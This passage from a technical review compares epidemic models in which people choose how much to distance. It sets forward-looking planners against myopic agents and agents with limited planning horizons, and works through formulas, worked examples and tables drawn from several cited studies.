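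In a 2023 example by Schnyder and colleagues, people who expect a vaccine after 100 generations behave as if none were coming, because the epidemic will be over by then. If they know the vaccine will arrive before the epidemic would end, they distance more the sooner it is due. Schnyder and colleagues find the same tendency when people know only the probabilities of different dates.

*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) solves a simpler case exactly. Infected people never recover, and the cost of distancing is proportional to how far a person reduces her risk. Full isolation has a cost per unit of time equal to 1/m of the infection cost. Olson and Reluga prove that there is only one equilibrium, in which people live normally at first and then isolate completely until the vaccine arrives, although one phase may be missing.

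The moment of the switch shows how continuation values work. If the vaccine is x units of time away, isolating until then costs x/m, so avoiding infection is worth 1 − x/m. Choosing units in which the transmission rate is 1, people start to isolate when

I(1 − x/m) = 1/m, or I = 1/(m − x)

In one example, m is 6 and the vaccine arrives after 6 units of time, with 2% of people infected at the start. People isolate for the last 2.87 units before the vaccine, starting when about 32% are infected. With a fixed infection cost of 1, they would have started at 17%. They wait longer because the isolation still ahead of them costs almost half as much as the disease.

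Distancing makes a large difference in this model only when the wait for the vaccine is neither very short nor very long. If the vaccine comes quickly, few people are infected before it arrives, and if it comes late, isolating for long enough costs too much. Olson and Reluga give the example of a disease that costs $1,000 to catch and $10 a week to avoid. Distancing then reduces the total burden substantially only if the vaccine arrives within 100 weeks.

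In their model, the selfish plan is also the best one for the community, which is not true of most epidemic games. They write that it is still unknown whether the game with recovery always has a single equilibrium.

### When other people's company matters

McAdams's *Nash SIR* adds the value of company to the kind of forward-looking model that Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer fitted to the United States. A healthy person who cuts a share d of her outings receives

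a₀ + a₁(1 − d) + a₂(1 − d)A

Here a₀ is the value of what she can do at home, a₁ the value of going out alone, and a₂ the value of company. The variable A measures how available other people are, and equals 1 when everyone is well and goes out as usual.

When others distance, an agent avoids less risk by staying at home, but she also misses less company. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are equal and nearly everyone is still well. If everyone else halves their outings, the risk she can avoid falls by half, but the pleasure she would give up falls by only a quarter, so she is less inclined to distance than before. If company were the only reason to go out, both would fall by half and the balance between them would stay the same.

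Other people's distancing can also make staying at home more attractive on balance, but only when infection is so rare that a person would go out anyway. For a given harm from infection, each moment therefore has only one symmetric equilibrium. But that harm depends on what people expect to happen later, so there may be several equilibria over the whole epidemic, each with a different self-fulfilling forecast. McAdams concludes that a political leader's public statements can affect the outcome by changing what people expect of one another.

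People in this model know the date, whether they have been ill, and when the vaccine will arrive, and they forecast the epidemic correctly. But someone who has not been ill cannot tell whether she is susceptible, infected without symptoms, or recovered from such an infection. If S is the share of people who are susceptible and N is the share who have not yet been ill, she puts her chance of being susceptible at S/N. People who recover without symptoms never find out that they are immune, so they keep distancing for as long as others who have not been ill.

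McAdams finds every equilibrium by working backward from the day of vaccination. He assumes a particular state of the epidemic on that day, which also fixes the harm from infection then, and traces both back in time. If the path reaches the actual starting numbers, it is an equilibrium. Otherwise, no equilibrium ends in that state. He repeats this for each possible final state.

### What a forward-looking agent must know and compute

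To choose her exposure on a given day, a person in these models needs to know:

- her own state of health, or the chance that she is still susceptible
- how many people are susceptible and how many are infected
- the transmission and recovery rates, and how much each reduction in contact lowers her risk
- what illness and distancing will cost her, now and later
- what they will cost other people, and how those people will behave on every later date
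- whether a vaccine or treatment will come, when it will arrive and how well it will work

An agent who plans over the whole epidemic must compute its course forward in time and her own prospects backward, repeating both until they are consistent. She must also assume that everyone else has done the same and that she will follow her plan when the time comes.

Phelan and Toda (2021) defend a version of this assumption in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which people base their behaviour on the current share of the population in each state of health. People do not need to know the history of the epidemic or agree on a plan, so the equilibrium does not require "implausibly sophisticated coordination".

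This makes the assumption easier to accept, but people still need the right rule for turning those shares into a forecast, and someone has to work out that rule. They also need to know the shares themselves, counting undiagnosed infections. Phelan and Toda suggest that small random surveys with antigen and antibody tests could supply these numbers, which the dinner guest in March 2020 didn't have.

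Modellers can also defend the equilibrium forecast without claiming that people make it. McAdams calls individually optimal behaviour a useful "fully-rational benchmark" that shows how far voluntary distancing could go if people pursued their own interests without mistakes. Reluga similarly interprets his equilibrium as the best outcome of a simple distancing policy and expects real behaviour to differ because people lack information and hold strong prior beliefs. McAdams accepts that simpler rules of thumb may predict an epidemic better if people's reasoning is less sophisticated.

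## Agents with a limited planning horizon

Few people can predict how an epidemic will develop over the next year, but many think beyond the present day. Some modellers therefore give their agents limited foresight, which they can do in two ways. They can set a short planning horizon, so that an agent weighs the consequences of her choice only over a short period. They can also give her a constant-conditions forecast, in which she assumes that prevalence will stay at today's level throughout that period.

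Many models combine a short planning horizon with incorrect forecasts, but neither requires the other. A person might forecast the next two weeks correctly and ignore everything after them, or plan for decades in the belief that prevalence will never change. Models of the first kind are rarer. Buckley and Vladimirsky point to such models of pedestrians finding their way through a crowd, and hope that epidemic modellers will develop their own.

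People who assume that current conditions will continue can distance more or less than they would with a correct forecast. Early in the worked example, infections double every three and a half days if nobody distances, so prevalence over two weeks averages about 5.5 times its starting level. Someone who expects prevalence to stay constant underestimates her chance of catching the disease later. She therefore overestimates the benefit of avoiding infection today and distances too much. After the peak, she overestimates her later risk and distances too little. The effect of a short planning horizon depends mainly on how much of an illness the horizon covers.

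### Planning again from each day's numbers

Fenichel, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive human behavior in epidemiological models*, combined a short horizon with a constant-conditions forecast. Susceptible people in their SIR epidemic choose how many contacts to have by repeating a procedure:

1. They observe how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered today.
2. They assume that these numbers will stay the same for a fixed period, say 14 days.
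3. Working backward from the end of that period, they find the number of contacts that gives them the highest expected payoff, allowing for the chance of infection and recovery.
4. They keep to that number for a short time, such as a day.
5. They observe the new state of the epidemic and plan again for the next 14 days.

A person who plans on 10 March for the period up to 24 March makes a new plan on 11 March for the period up to 25 March, so she carries out only the first day of each plan. If prevalence has risen overnight from 1% to 1.2%, she expects it to stay at 1.2%, no matter how often it has risen before.

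Buckley and Vladimirsky call this "stroboscopic" planning, because people see the epidemic as a series of still images. They list several advantages. People don't need to predict the epidemic or know when it will end. They also don't try to anticipate one another's plans, so the modeller doesn't need to find a Nash equilibrium. If something unexpected happens, people take it into account the next time they plan.

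### Why people may protect themselves only at intermediate horizons

Nardin, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics*, studied what happens when the horizon changes and everything else stays the same. Their agents choose between living normally and taking a precaution, such as wearing a mask, that reduces the risk of infection by a fixed percentage. They know the current prevalence and expect it to last for the next H days. If f is a person's daily risk of infection, she expects to remain uninfected for

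(1/f − 1)(1 − (1 − f)^H)

of those days. She works out in a similar way how long she will be ill and how long she will be recovered, multiplies each time by its daily payoff, and chooses the behaviour with the higher total.

Nardin and colleagues consider two invented diseases, both with an R0 of 2. A healthy person receives a payoff of 1 per day, or 0.95 if she protects herself. The mild disease lasts eight days on average, lowers the daily payoff to 0.6 and causes no lasting harm. The severe one lasts 65 days and lowers the payoff to 0.1, and people who recover from it receive 0.95 per day. Protection reduces the risk of catching the mild disease by 99% and the severe one by 90%.

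If nobody took precautions, prevalence would peak at about 15% in both epidemics. The formulas give the following prevalence at which people would begin to protect themselves:

| Planning horizon | Severe disease | Mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 14% |
| 45 days | 11% | 17% |
| 90 days | 7% | Never |

The simulations fit these thresholds. With a horizon of one day, nobody takes precautions against either disease. For the severe disease, a 30-day horizon is too short to change anything, but horizons of 45 and 90 days lower the peak and prolong the epidemic. For the mild disease, only the 30-day horizon has any effect, and the effect is small because prevalence barely passes the threshold.

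This follows from the payoffs. The mild illness lowers a person's payoff by 0.4 per day for eight days, or 3.2 in total. Protection lowers it by 0.05 per day, or 4.5 over 90 days, so someone who looks 90 days ahead would rather catch the disease and, in the paper's words, "get it over with". Over 30 days, the loss from protection is only 1.5, so protection is worthwhile if the risk of infection is high enough. Over a single day, even at 15% prevalence, the chance of infection is about 3%, and at most one day of illness counts. The expected loss from infection is then about 0.01, less than the 0.05 loss from protection.

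People with a 30-day horizon take precautions against the mild disease because they do not realise that they may need to keep protecting themselves for another 30 days after that.

The severe disease is bad enough to justify protection at much longer horizons. But if the horizon is very long, people expect to catch the disease even with protection, so protection no longer seems worthwhile (the fatalism effect). By the formulas, this happens at a horizon of about 11 years when prevalence is 10%.

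When protection is less effective, people may take precautions at moderate prevalence but abandon them at high prevalence because they expect to be infected anyway. Nardin and colleagues warn that public messages that exaggerate the risk could therefore backfire. In their simulations of the severe disease, however, moderate exaggeration, with a prevalence of 5% seeming like 14%, lowers the peak but also prolongs the epidemic and causes further waves.

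Further waves of the severe disease also appear when people reconsider their behaviour more often. In the main simulations they do so about once every 100 days, too rarely to respond much. If they respond faster, infections fall, many people drop their precautions, and infections rise again.

The model's assumption that people compare only two plans, protecting themselves throughout the horizon or not at all, is questionable. Nardin and colleagues justify it by arguing that if prevalence stays constant, the best choice today will remain the best. But their results show that someone with only one day left would not use protection, so the best plan may be to stop protecting oneself before the horizon ends. Fenichel and colleagues' agents can allow for this because they work backward from the last day.

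### The horizon that minimises infections

If very short and very long horizons both discourage caution, infections should be lowest at some horizon in between. Espinoza, Marathe and colleagues (2021) looked for this horizon in *Asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior*, using a model of COVID-19 based on Fenichel and colleagues' procedure. Total infections were lowest when people looked 20 to 25 days ahead.

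The disease in this model has an R0 of 2.4. Infected people have no symptoms for the first five days on average. Half then develop symptoms, and the rest never do. Both groups recover after another nine days on average. People without symptoms behave as if they were susceptible, and others treat them as harmless. Everyone discounts the future by 5% per year and expects both prevalence and other people's contacts to stay constant throughout the planning horizon.

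The daily payoff from C contacts is (48C − C²)^0.1, which is highest at 24 contacts. Halving that number lowers the payoff by less than 3%, whereas a person with symptoms receives no payoff until she recovers. Since half of all infections cause no symptoms, an infected person loses 4.5 days' payoff on average, about as much as she would lose by halving her contacts for five months. Espinoza and colleagues chose the contact figures without suitable data on behaviour.

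People with a short horizon ignore part of the illness, while those with a long one give great weight to life after recovery, when they can meet others without risk. The constant-conditions forecast makes people with a long horizon overvalue immunity even more, because at the height of the epidemic they expect the danger to last for months.

The horizon that minimised infections stayed between 20 and 25 days as the share of asymptomatic infections and their contagiousness varied. It changed with R0 and with how much payoff people lost while infected, so the figure does not carry over to other diseases. This horizon may not be the one that makes people best off once the payoff they lose by distancing is included.

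Even for the same disease, the planning horizon that minimises infections depends on the mix of people in the population. *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* (Espinoza, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) divides people into risk-takers and risk-evaders, whose precautions reduce their chance of infection by 30%. Each group has its own horizon, and the best pair of horizons changes with the share of risk-takers. The evaders' horizon usually matters more, unless most people are risk-takers.

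People in the main simulations know the true prevalence. When they see only half or a quarter of infections, both groups distance less, especially the evaders.

### What counts at the end of the horizon

A modeller who gives people a limited planning horizon must also decide how to treat the time after it ends. In Fenichel and colleagues' model, people plan as if the epidemic will be over by then. But someone may still be ill on the last day of the horizon, and the modeller can either count the rest of that person's illness or ignore it.

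As an example, suppose that prevalence is 1%, that a person expects it to stay there, and that illness lowers her payoff by 5 per day for ten days on average. The table gives the share of her normal exposure that she gives up today.

| Planning horizon | Only illness within the horizon counts | The whole illness counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| 7 days | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| 30 days | 13.4% | 13.8% |
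| 100 days | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| 365 days | 5.4% | 5.3% |

If only illness within the horizon counts, people are most careful when they look about 37 days ahead. At 4% prevalence, they are most careful when they look about 26 days ahead. If the whole illness counts, people are always more careful with a shorter horizon. As the horizon shrinks to zero, the person becomes the myopic agent of the earlier example.

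The finding that people with short horizons take few precautions depends on ignoring harm that comes after the horizon. At horizons of a month or more, including that harm makes little difference, because most of an illness caught today falls within the horizon.

Buckley and Vladimirsky point out that when people plan from repeated snapshots, the results depend strongly on the length of the horizon and on how often people plan again, and the modeller has to justify what happens at the end of the horizon. Models with a distant horizon also need an end condition. In their own 100-day simulation, everyone expects a cure on the last day, so people relax their precautions during the final ten days or so and infections rise slightly.

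### Looking far ahead but expecting no change

A modeller can avoid a fixed horizon by discounting future payoffs gradually. *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni, 2023) uses an infinite horizon in which each day counts 10% less than the day before. A payoff one week away has 48% of the weight of today's, and one a month away has 4%. People in the model expect current conditions to last for ever, but the discounting limits the effect of this error on their choices.

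In this model, a person's social activity a is 1 in normal life and 0 in full isolation. She receives log a − a + 1 each day, which is highest when a is 1, and loses U on each day that she is infected. If δ is the discount factor, here 0.9, and μ is the daily chance of recovery, the infection cost is

α = U/(1 − δ(1 − μ))

Now let r be the daily risk of infection for a person who lives normally, given current prevalence and other people's activity. Someone with activity a then faces a risk of ra. Because she expects every future day to be like today, her total expected payoff is approximately today's balance of benefit and risk, multiplied by a constant:

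(log a − a + 1 − αδra)/(1 − δ)

Dividing by 1 − δ does not affect which activity is best, so the future drops out of the choice. If she becomes slightly more active, her daily payoff rises at the rate 1/a − 1 and her expected loss at the rate αδr. The two are equal when

a = 1/(1 + αδr)

A myopic agent with the same daily payoff and a fixed infection cost of αδ would behave in exactly the same way. Nemati Fard and colleagues note that epidemiologists have used formulas of this form for decades without deriving them from planning. A modeller who sees people respond only to current conditions therefore can't conclude that they care only about the present.

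With an R0 of 3 and infections that last ten days, an α of 10 makes each day of illness as bad as a day at about 6% of normal activity. If everyone, including infected people, responds to everyone else in this way, activity settles at about 97% of normal when prevalence is 1% and at 82% when it is 10%.

The formula leaves out the fatalism effect because its derivation treats the daily risk of infection as very small. Without that approximation, the expected loss from infection is αδra/(1 − δ + δra) instead of αδra/(1 − δ). At 10% prevalence, a person faces a 3% daily risk if she and everyone else live normally, and her motive to reduce that risk is about 38% weaker than the formula implies.

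The error grows as people become more patient. Nemati Fard and colleagues point out that without discounting, nobody in their model would have reason to distance themselves, because people who expect the danger to last forever expect to be infected sooner or later. Yet in their formula, people respond more strongly as the discount factor δ approaches 1. The formula therefore works only for fairly impatient people or very low risks.

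A discount of 10% per day is much steeper than the 5% per year in the models of Espinoza and colleagues. Nemati Fard and colleagues say the discount also accounts for the hope of a vaccine or cure, and that they chose a low δ so that people would not speculate about the distant future. Their results did not change qualitatively when they varied δ between 0.8 and 0.95. However, with a 10% daily discount, all future days together weigh only about nine times as much as today, which brings back much of the short horizon they wanted to avoid.

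In their simulations, the effect of caution depends heavily on which current conditions people can observe. If people know only the prevalence in the whole population, even strong caution reduces total infections relatively little. If they know which of their own contacts are infected, people near an outbreak withdraw early, and strong caution almost stops the epidemic.

### Planners, followers and people who ignore the epidemic

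Buckley and Vladimirsky compare the main game-theoretic approaches by what people plan and what they can predict. They include imitation dynamics but do not treat myopic optimisers as a separate class.

| | Imitation | Repeated snapshots | Mean-field game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people plan ahead? | No | Yes, again and again over a short horizon | Yes, once, up to a fixed date |
| Do they predict how prevalence will change? | No | No | Yes |
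| How do they respond to surprises? | Automatically | Automatically | Only if they plan again |
| How much computing does the modeller need? | Little | Most | Much |

Planning from snapshots is the easiest kind of planning for people to do, but it is the hardest to simulate because the modeller must run another backward calculation for each new plan.

All three approaches usually assume that everyone reasons in the same way. Buckley and Vladimirsky instead mix three kinds of people. "Optimizers" plan over the whole period and forecast it correctly, including what the others will do. "Followers" adopt the average contact rate of susceptible people. "Reckless" people live normally, regardless of prevalence. The groups differ only while susceptible, since infected and recovered people have no infection to avoid in the near term.

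The disease is the same as in the earlier simulation, where prevalence peaked at 27% when everyone planned. If half the population is reckless and the other half plans, prevalence peaks at 37.8% and about 1.7% of people die. If followers replace half of the planners, the peak rises to 41.6% and deaths to about 1.9%, even though the remaining planners distance somewhat more.

Followers become more careful over time. At first most of the people they copy are reckless, so they live almost normally. But reckless people soon catch the disease, and after about 18 days most of the susceptible people left to copy are planners. This shift depends on the assumption that followers copy only susceptible people. If they also copied people who had recovered and gone back to normal life, they would be less careful.

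People can also change from one type to another. In one simulation, everyone starts as a planner, but each person may switch to either of the other types at a rate of once in 30 days and switch back at the same rate. Prevalence then peaks at 38.3% instead of 27%. This peak is slightly higher than if half the population had been reckless from the start and nobody switched.

The planners know they may lapse and take this into account. In another version, planners become more likely to turn reckless out of frustration as they give up more contact. They therefore see more people than they otherwise would, to reduce the chance of a lapse, and more people are infected between about day 15 and day 35. They still cut their contacts noticeably near the peak.

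## Where the predictions agree and where they differ

A person who plans over the whole epidemic can behave exactly like someone who looks only at today's infections. Schnyder and colleagues prove this with an exact solution in *Understanding Nash epidemics*. In equilibrium, their forward-looking agents distance in proportion to current prevalence, as myopic agents do. Two years earlier, Carnehl and colleagues knew of no formula for the equilibrium behaviour of forward-looking agents in an SIR model.

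### Why planners respond to current prevalence

The model measures time in disease generations and describes behaviour by k, which is R0 multiplied by exposure. A person loses (R0 − k)² per generation by distancing, so she loses R0² per generation in full isolation. She loses α in total from an infection.

The value of being infected is always −α, because the illness is equally bad whenever she catches it. Let V be the value of still being susceptible. It is negative at first, because she may fall ill later, and rises to zero by the end of the epidemic. (Both values leave out the cost of distancing, which everyone bears alike in this model.) V and the susceptible share S change as follows:

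dV/dt = (V + α)kI

dS/dt = −SkI

The gap between the two values, V + α, is what a susceptible person gains by avoiding infection now. It grows at the proportional rate kI while S shrinks at the same rate, so the product S(V + α) is constant. At the end of the epidemic, V is zero and S is s_f, the share of people who never catch the disease, so the product equals αs_f throughout.

People in this model do not know their own state of health, so each puts her chance of being susceptible at S. Slightly more contact raises her expected loss from infection at the rate S(V + α)I, or αs_f·I, and reduces her cost of distancing at the rate 2(R0 − k). At the best choice the two are equal, which gives the paper's final formula:

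k = R0 − (αs_f/2)I

This formula still depends on the future, because s_f depends on the whole epidemic. Someone who is still susceptible has probability s_f/S of never being infected, so avoiding infection today is worth αs_f/S to her. This is the fatalism effect in its simplest form. As the epidemic goes on, a susceptible person has more to lose because her chance of escaping infection rises, but each person is also less likely to be susceptible, and the two changes cancel exactly.

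A myopic agent who knows she is susceptible would choose k = R0 − (α/2)I. The planner therefore acts like a myopic agent whose infection cost is multiplied by s_f. Without a vaccine, s_f is never more than 1/R0, so with an R0 of 3 the planner gives infection at most a third of the weight that the myopic agent does.

Schnyder and colleagues suggest that policymakers could teach the public to distance in proportion to prevalence and to the infection cost. People would also need to know how strongly to respond, which would require an estimate of s_f.

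### What the exact solution assumes

The result depends on five conditions:

- The cost of distancing rises with the square of the contact that people give up.
- Everyone bears this cost, including people who are infected or already immune.
- The infection cost is constant. If hospitals filled up and care got worse, people would have more reason to distance at the peak.
- People do not discount the future.
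- Any vaccine comes too late to matter.

A vaccine begins to matter if it arrives within roughly α/R0² generations. This is how long a person could isolate fully before isolation harmed her as much as the illness would. In the worked example, it is 100 days.

The second condition fits diseases that many people carry without knowing it but that can do great harm later, such as HIV. People must still know the prevalence, which a government could estimate, for instance, by testing sewage.

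If people know their state of health and only the susceptible distance, the cancellation no longer occurs. A susceptible person's distancing then depends on the gap itself, which grows during the epidemic, instead of on the gap multiplied by S. Distancing is therefore strongest some time after infections peak, whereas in the exact solution it is strongest at the peak. Schnyder and colleagues nevertheless describe the two kinds of epidemic as qualitatively similar.

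The exact solution also assumes that a susceptible person's risk depends on her own behaviour and on prevalence, but not on how careful infected people are. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, December 2025) relaxes this assumption by letting the behaviour of both the susceptible and the infected person affect the chance of infection. Distancing remains proportional to prevalence and to the infection cost, and it is stronger when a susceptible person can do more to reduce her own risk.

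### The same disease with and without foresight

Both kinds of agent follow the same type of rule but can produce very different epidemics. In the worked example, R0 is 3 and about 15% of people escape infection if everyone plans as in the exact solution. The table compares these planners with myopic agents who assign infection its full cost of 50.

| | Nobody distances | Planners | Myopic agents |
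|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure given up at 1% prevalence | 0% | 2.3% | 15% |
| Peak prevalence | 30% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 85% | 72% |
| Expected loss per person | 47 | 45 | 53 |

The last row adds the losses from illness and distancing. Myopic agents lose more than they would if everyone ignored the disease. Their distancing reduces losses from illness by about 11 but adds about 17 in lost contact, even if only susceptible people distance. Many of them are infected later anyway. They would do better in this comparison if a vaccine arrived partway through, because their epidemic is slower and more people would still be uninfected.

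The difference in peak height persists for more severe diseases. When α is very large, Schnyder and colleagues find that prevalence peaks at about 2R0(R0 − 1)/α. The myopic formula gives 2(R0 − 1)/α, so the planners' peak is R0 times as high.

For milder diseases, planners may hardly respond. With an R0 of 4, Schnyder and colleagues find that distancing is very weak when α is below about 59 (equivalent to 3.7 generations of full isolation). When α is between 59 and about 139 (8.7 generations), people distance briefly around the peak, which lowers it but has little effect on the total number infected. They distance long enough to reduce the total considerably only when α is above 139.

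Foresight can also reverse a health measure's effect on peak prevalence. Suppose better masks reduce β from 0.4 to 0.3 for the whole epidemic, while the costs of infection and distancing stay the same. Among myopic agents, peak prevalence rises slightly, as in the earlier example. Among the planners in the exact solution, it falls from about 31% to 17%. Without the masks, only about 5% of the planners would escape infection, so they have little reason to be careful. With the masks, about 15% escape, and they cut their exposure by 2.3% for each percentage point of prevalence, instead of about 1%.

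This reversal depends on the masks staying in use. Dasaratha shows that if people have already cut their activity by more than half, a brief fall in the chance of transmission can temporarily increase new infections, whether agents are short-sighted or forward-looking. For forward-looking agents, this result assumes that the brief change does not alter their expectations about the rest of the epidemic. A lasting change does alter those expectations, which changes the value of avoiding infection today.

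Models with either kind of agent also predict the same general shape for an epidemic. In the exact solution for forward-looking agents, exposure depends only on prevalence, so the proof in *Epidemics with Behavior* that prevalence has a single peak applies to them too. Carnehl and colleagues proved their conclusions for myopic agents, then checked them in simulations with forward-looking ones. The simulations support the main results, including that distancing fatigue does not cause a second wave on its own.

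The total number of infections may not differ much either. Dasaratha simulates myopic agents facing a disease with an R0 of 2.5. If infection is as bad as losing six months of normal activity, 61% of people eventually catch the disease. Halving that harm to three months raises the total only to 64%, compared with 88% if infection does no harm. Moderate fatalism, which lowers the effective harm of infection in the same way, would therefore be hard to detect from the final total.

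### Why some models find that short-sighted people distance less

In the worked example, short-sighted agents are far more cautious than forward-looking ones. In other models, the short-sighted agents are less cautious, mainly because they ignore part of the harm of an infection.

*A Dynamic Population Model of Strategic Interaction and Migration under Epidemic Risk* (Elokda, Bolognani and Hota, 2021) simulates people who choose up to six contacts a day. A day with six contacts brings a payoff of 1, and each day of illness with symptoms subtracts 10. Infected people have no symptoms at first, and half of them later fall ill, for 25 days on average. The expected loss from an infection is therefore 125, equal to the payoff from 125 days with six contacts each.

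In one simulation, a lockdown limits everyone without symptoms to two contacts a day. Completely myopic people use their full allowance throughout the epidemic. Forward-looking people go below it when infections are high, which reduces both the peak and the total number of infections. Average welfare is higher when people are forward-looking.

The timing of the harm explains the result. Someone infected today cannot have symptoms before tomorrow, so a person who counts only today's payoff ignores the harm of catching the disease. The forward-looking agents assume that current conditions will continue, so the comparison shows the effect of caring about later harm rather than of predicting later prevalence.

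*Behavioral epidemiology* also finds less distancing among myopic agents, those with a discount factor of zero, but the explanation is less clear. In the main version of the model, where people look ahead, they give up about 55% of their social activities at first and about 50% later under the government's best policy, while the government closes roughly 40% of the economy for about 14 months. With myopic agents, distancing and lockdown follow a similar course. The lockdown is stricter but stays below the maximum for most of the pandemic because the government also wants to protect economic output.

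*Behavioral epidemiology* attributes the reduced caution to myopic agents giving less weight to the costs of infection. But even a myopic agent counts the full one-off cost of infection, about 524 days' wages. Setting the discount factor to zero removes only the later costs. On the paper's figures, these are about 30 days' future wages for a 0.3% risk of death and about 50 days' wages for the prospect of infecting one other person.

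Myopic agents also ignore the benefit of becoming immune. Under the best policy, about a third of Americans catch the disease, so early in the epidemic immunity is worth at least 170 days' wages. By this rough calculation, agents who ignore both the later harm and the later benefit should be more cautious than planners. But the modellers re-estimated the costs of infection and distancing after they set the discount factor to zero, so the fall in distancing may come from the new estimates rather than from short-sightedness.

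Dasaratha's extension isolates the effect of foresight more cleanly because it keeps the infection cost fixed. A forward-looking agent whose full infection cost is C behaves as if the cost were C̃, which is always less than C and corresponds to the gap η − L in the earlier model. She is therefore more active than a myopic agent at any given state of the epidemic.

C̃ lies between (1 − p)C and C, where p is the chance that a susceptible person would catch the disease if nobody distanced from then on. With an R0 of 2.5, p is about 0.88 at the start, so C̃ could be from 12% to 100% of C. Late in the epidemic, C̃ approaches C because little risk remains. It is also close to C at the beginning if there are few cases and people discount the future, since the main wave is still far off. Under discounting, the two kinds of agent should therefore differ most between these two stages.

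### Observations that could tell the assumptions apart

People whose distancing closely tracks current prevalence may still be forward-looking. In the worked example, a planner whose infection cost is 50 chooses the same exposure on every day of the epidemic as a myopic agent whose infection cost is just under 8. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from data on infections and contacts alone. They also need to know how bad people think an infection would be.

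Comparing dates with equal prevalence before and after the peak is somewhat more informative. A myopic agent with constant costs behaves the same on both dates. A planner distances more on the later date if she knows she is still susceptible and does not discount the future. But fatigue would make either kind of agent distance less by then, and the planners in the exact solution would not change their behavior. Failing to find more distancing after the peak would therefore be only weak evidence that people are myopic.

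Researchers could also look for people who accept a loss today for a later benefit. In another simulation by Elokda and colleagues, people can move between two zones, one allowing four contacts a day and the other two. People lose 2 points when they move, and the two extra contacts bring a third of a point per day, so without the disease, six days of extra contact make up for the loss from moving to the less restricted zone. Someone with a discount factor of zero would never move. In the model, moving is worthwhile only if each day counts at least six sevenths, or about 86%, as much as the day before.

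The forward-looking people in this simulation use a discount factor of 0.9. At first some move to the less restricted zone, but when infections rise there, people leave for the stricter one and take the disease with them. Prevalence of symptomatic infection peaks at 11.1% in the less restricted zone and 9.5% in the other. From about day 50 some people move back, and a second wave begins in the zone they had left. Because the simulated people expect current conditions to last, similar moves by real people would show that they care about the future, but not that they can forecast an epidemic.

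The predictions differ most clearly when people get news about the future while current prevalence stays the same. Suppose that early in the worked example, when prevalence is 1%, people unexpectedly learn that a perfect vaccine will protect everyone tomorrow. A planner who had been giving up 2.3% of her normal exposure would now give up almost 15%, because she is no longer likely to be infected later. A myopic agent who had behaved identically until then would still give up 2.3%. So would a person who plans ahead but assumes current conditions will continue, if she leaves the vaccine out of her forecast.

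In this example, news of a vaccine due in a year should have little effect even on a perfect planner, because it is too far off. News that moves the date from six months away to one month away should make her more careful, and news of a delay should make her less careful.

News about treatment is harder to interpret because its effect on a myopic agent depends on when the treatment will arrive. Even a myopic agent considers the later course of an illness caught today, so she may become less careful if a cure due next week would shorten it. A cure due in three months would come too late for someone infected now, so it does not affect a myopic agent, but it gives a planner a reason to postpone infection.

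Announced lockdowns and reopenings offer a similar test if researchers measure behaviour between the announcement and the day the rules change. Before a lockdown, planners may distance more because they expect less risk afterwards, or they may see friends while they still can. Either change would be evidence that people look ahead.

In all these cases, the news about the future must not change what people believe about the present. If a government announces a lockdown, people may conclude that the virus is more common or more dangerous than they had thought, and a myopic agent would then stay at home too. Researchers therefore need to ask people how common and how severe they think the disease is now, or give everyone the same information about both and vary only the news about the future.

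## Whether an uncertain trajectory makes people short-sighted

Some modellers choose myopic agents because they think that real people could hardly have behaved in any other way. Their argument has three steps:

1. Early in an outbreak, nobody can forecast the trajectory of the epidemic.
2. People who cannot forecast do not plan far ahead.
3. They therefore respond to present conditions, and an agent who maximises the payoff of the moment describes them well.

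Dasaratha begins with myopic agents partly to avoid assuming "perfect knowledge of the future path of the disease". In *A Behavioural SIR Model*, Di Guilmi, Galanis and Baskozos point out that people lack full information about the epidemic and cannot foresee the exact effect of their own decisions. They think it more reasonable to assume that people use rules of thumb, or "heuristics based on the available information".

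Another reason modellers assume myopic agents is that they make the mathematics easier, and Dasaratha says that they give him sharper results. *Behavioral epidemiology* cites both tractability and a "thumb rule which approximates some reality", but only the second is a claim about how people behave. A modeller who wants only easier mathematics can check the results afterwards with forward-looking agents, as Dasaratha does.

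### A rule of thumb based on reported cases

Di Guilmi and colleagues build their model around such a rule. Each day, everyone chooses either to keep their distance or to live normally. The share who keep their distance is

P = 1/(1 + e^(c − an))

Here n is the number of new confirmed cases that day, as a share of the population, and c is how much people lose by distancing. The parameter a, which Di Guilmi and colleagues call risk perception, measures how strongly people react to a given number of cases. Everyone sees the same n, but people differ in ways the modeller cannot observe, so some stay at home while others go out. Government restrictions lower c, because people who stay at home then miss less. The model uses confirmed cases because the media and officials reported them every day.

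In the simulations, a stricter intervention never makes up for a delay. If the government lifts its restrictions before the peak, a second wave can follow, but people's own caution then limits it.

Di Guilmi and colleagues choose a by assuming that 10% of people keep their distance in normal times and that 90% do so when new cases in a single day reach 5% of the population. This makes a about 88 and c about 2.2. With these values, the rule produces very little early caution: in a country of 67 million people, 1,000 new cases a day would raise the share who keep their distance from 10% to 10.01%. Yet the model was a response to British survey data from March 2020, in which people avoided public places before the government told them to. To reproduce that behaviour, a would have to be far larger, or people would have to react to something other than their own country's daily cases.

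The rule also differs from the behaviour of a myopic agent because it contains no infection cost and no calculation of risk. A large value of a could mean that people fear catching the disease this week, or that they take today's cases as a sign that hospitals will be full next month.

New cases even contain some information about the future. In the worked example, when prevalence first reaches 1% and nobody is distancing, about 0.3% of the population catches the disease each day. When prevalence falls back to 1% after the peak, less than 0.1% does. People who follow new cases are therefore more careful on the way up than on the way down, much as if they knew where the epidemic was heading. A myopic agent with constant costs behaves the same way on both dates. So people who respond only to present conditions aren't necessarily maximising their present payoff.

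### What people could not forecast

The claim that nobody can forecast an epidemic combines several kinds of ignorance, and they do not all favour myopic agents.

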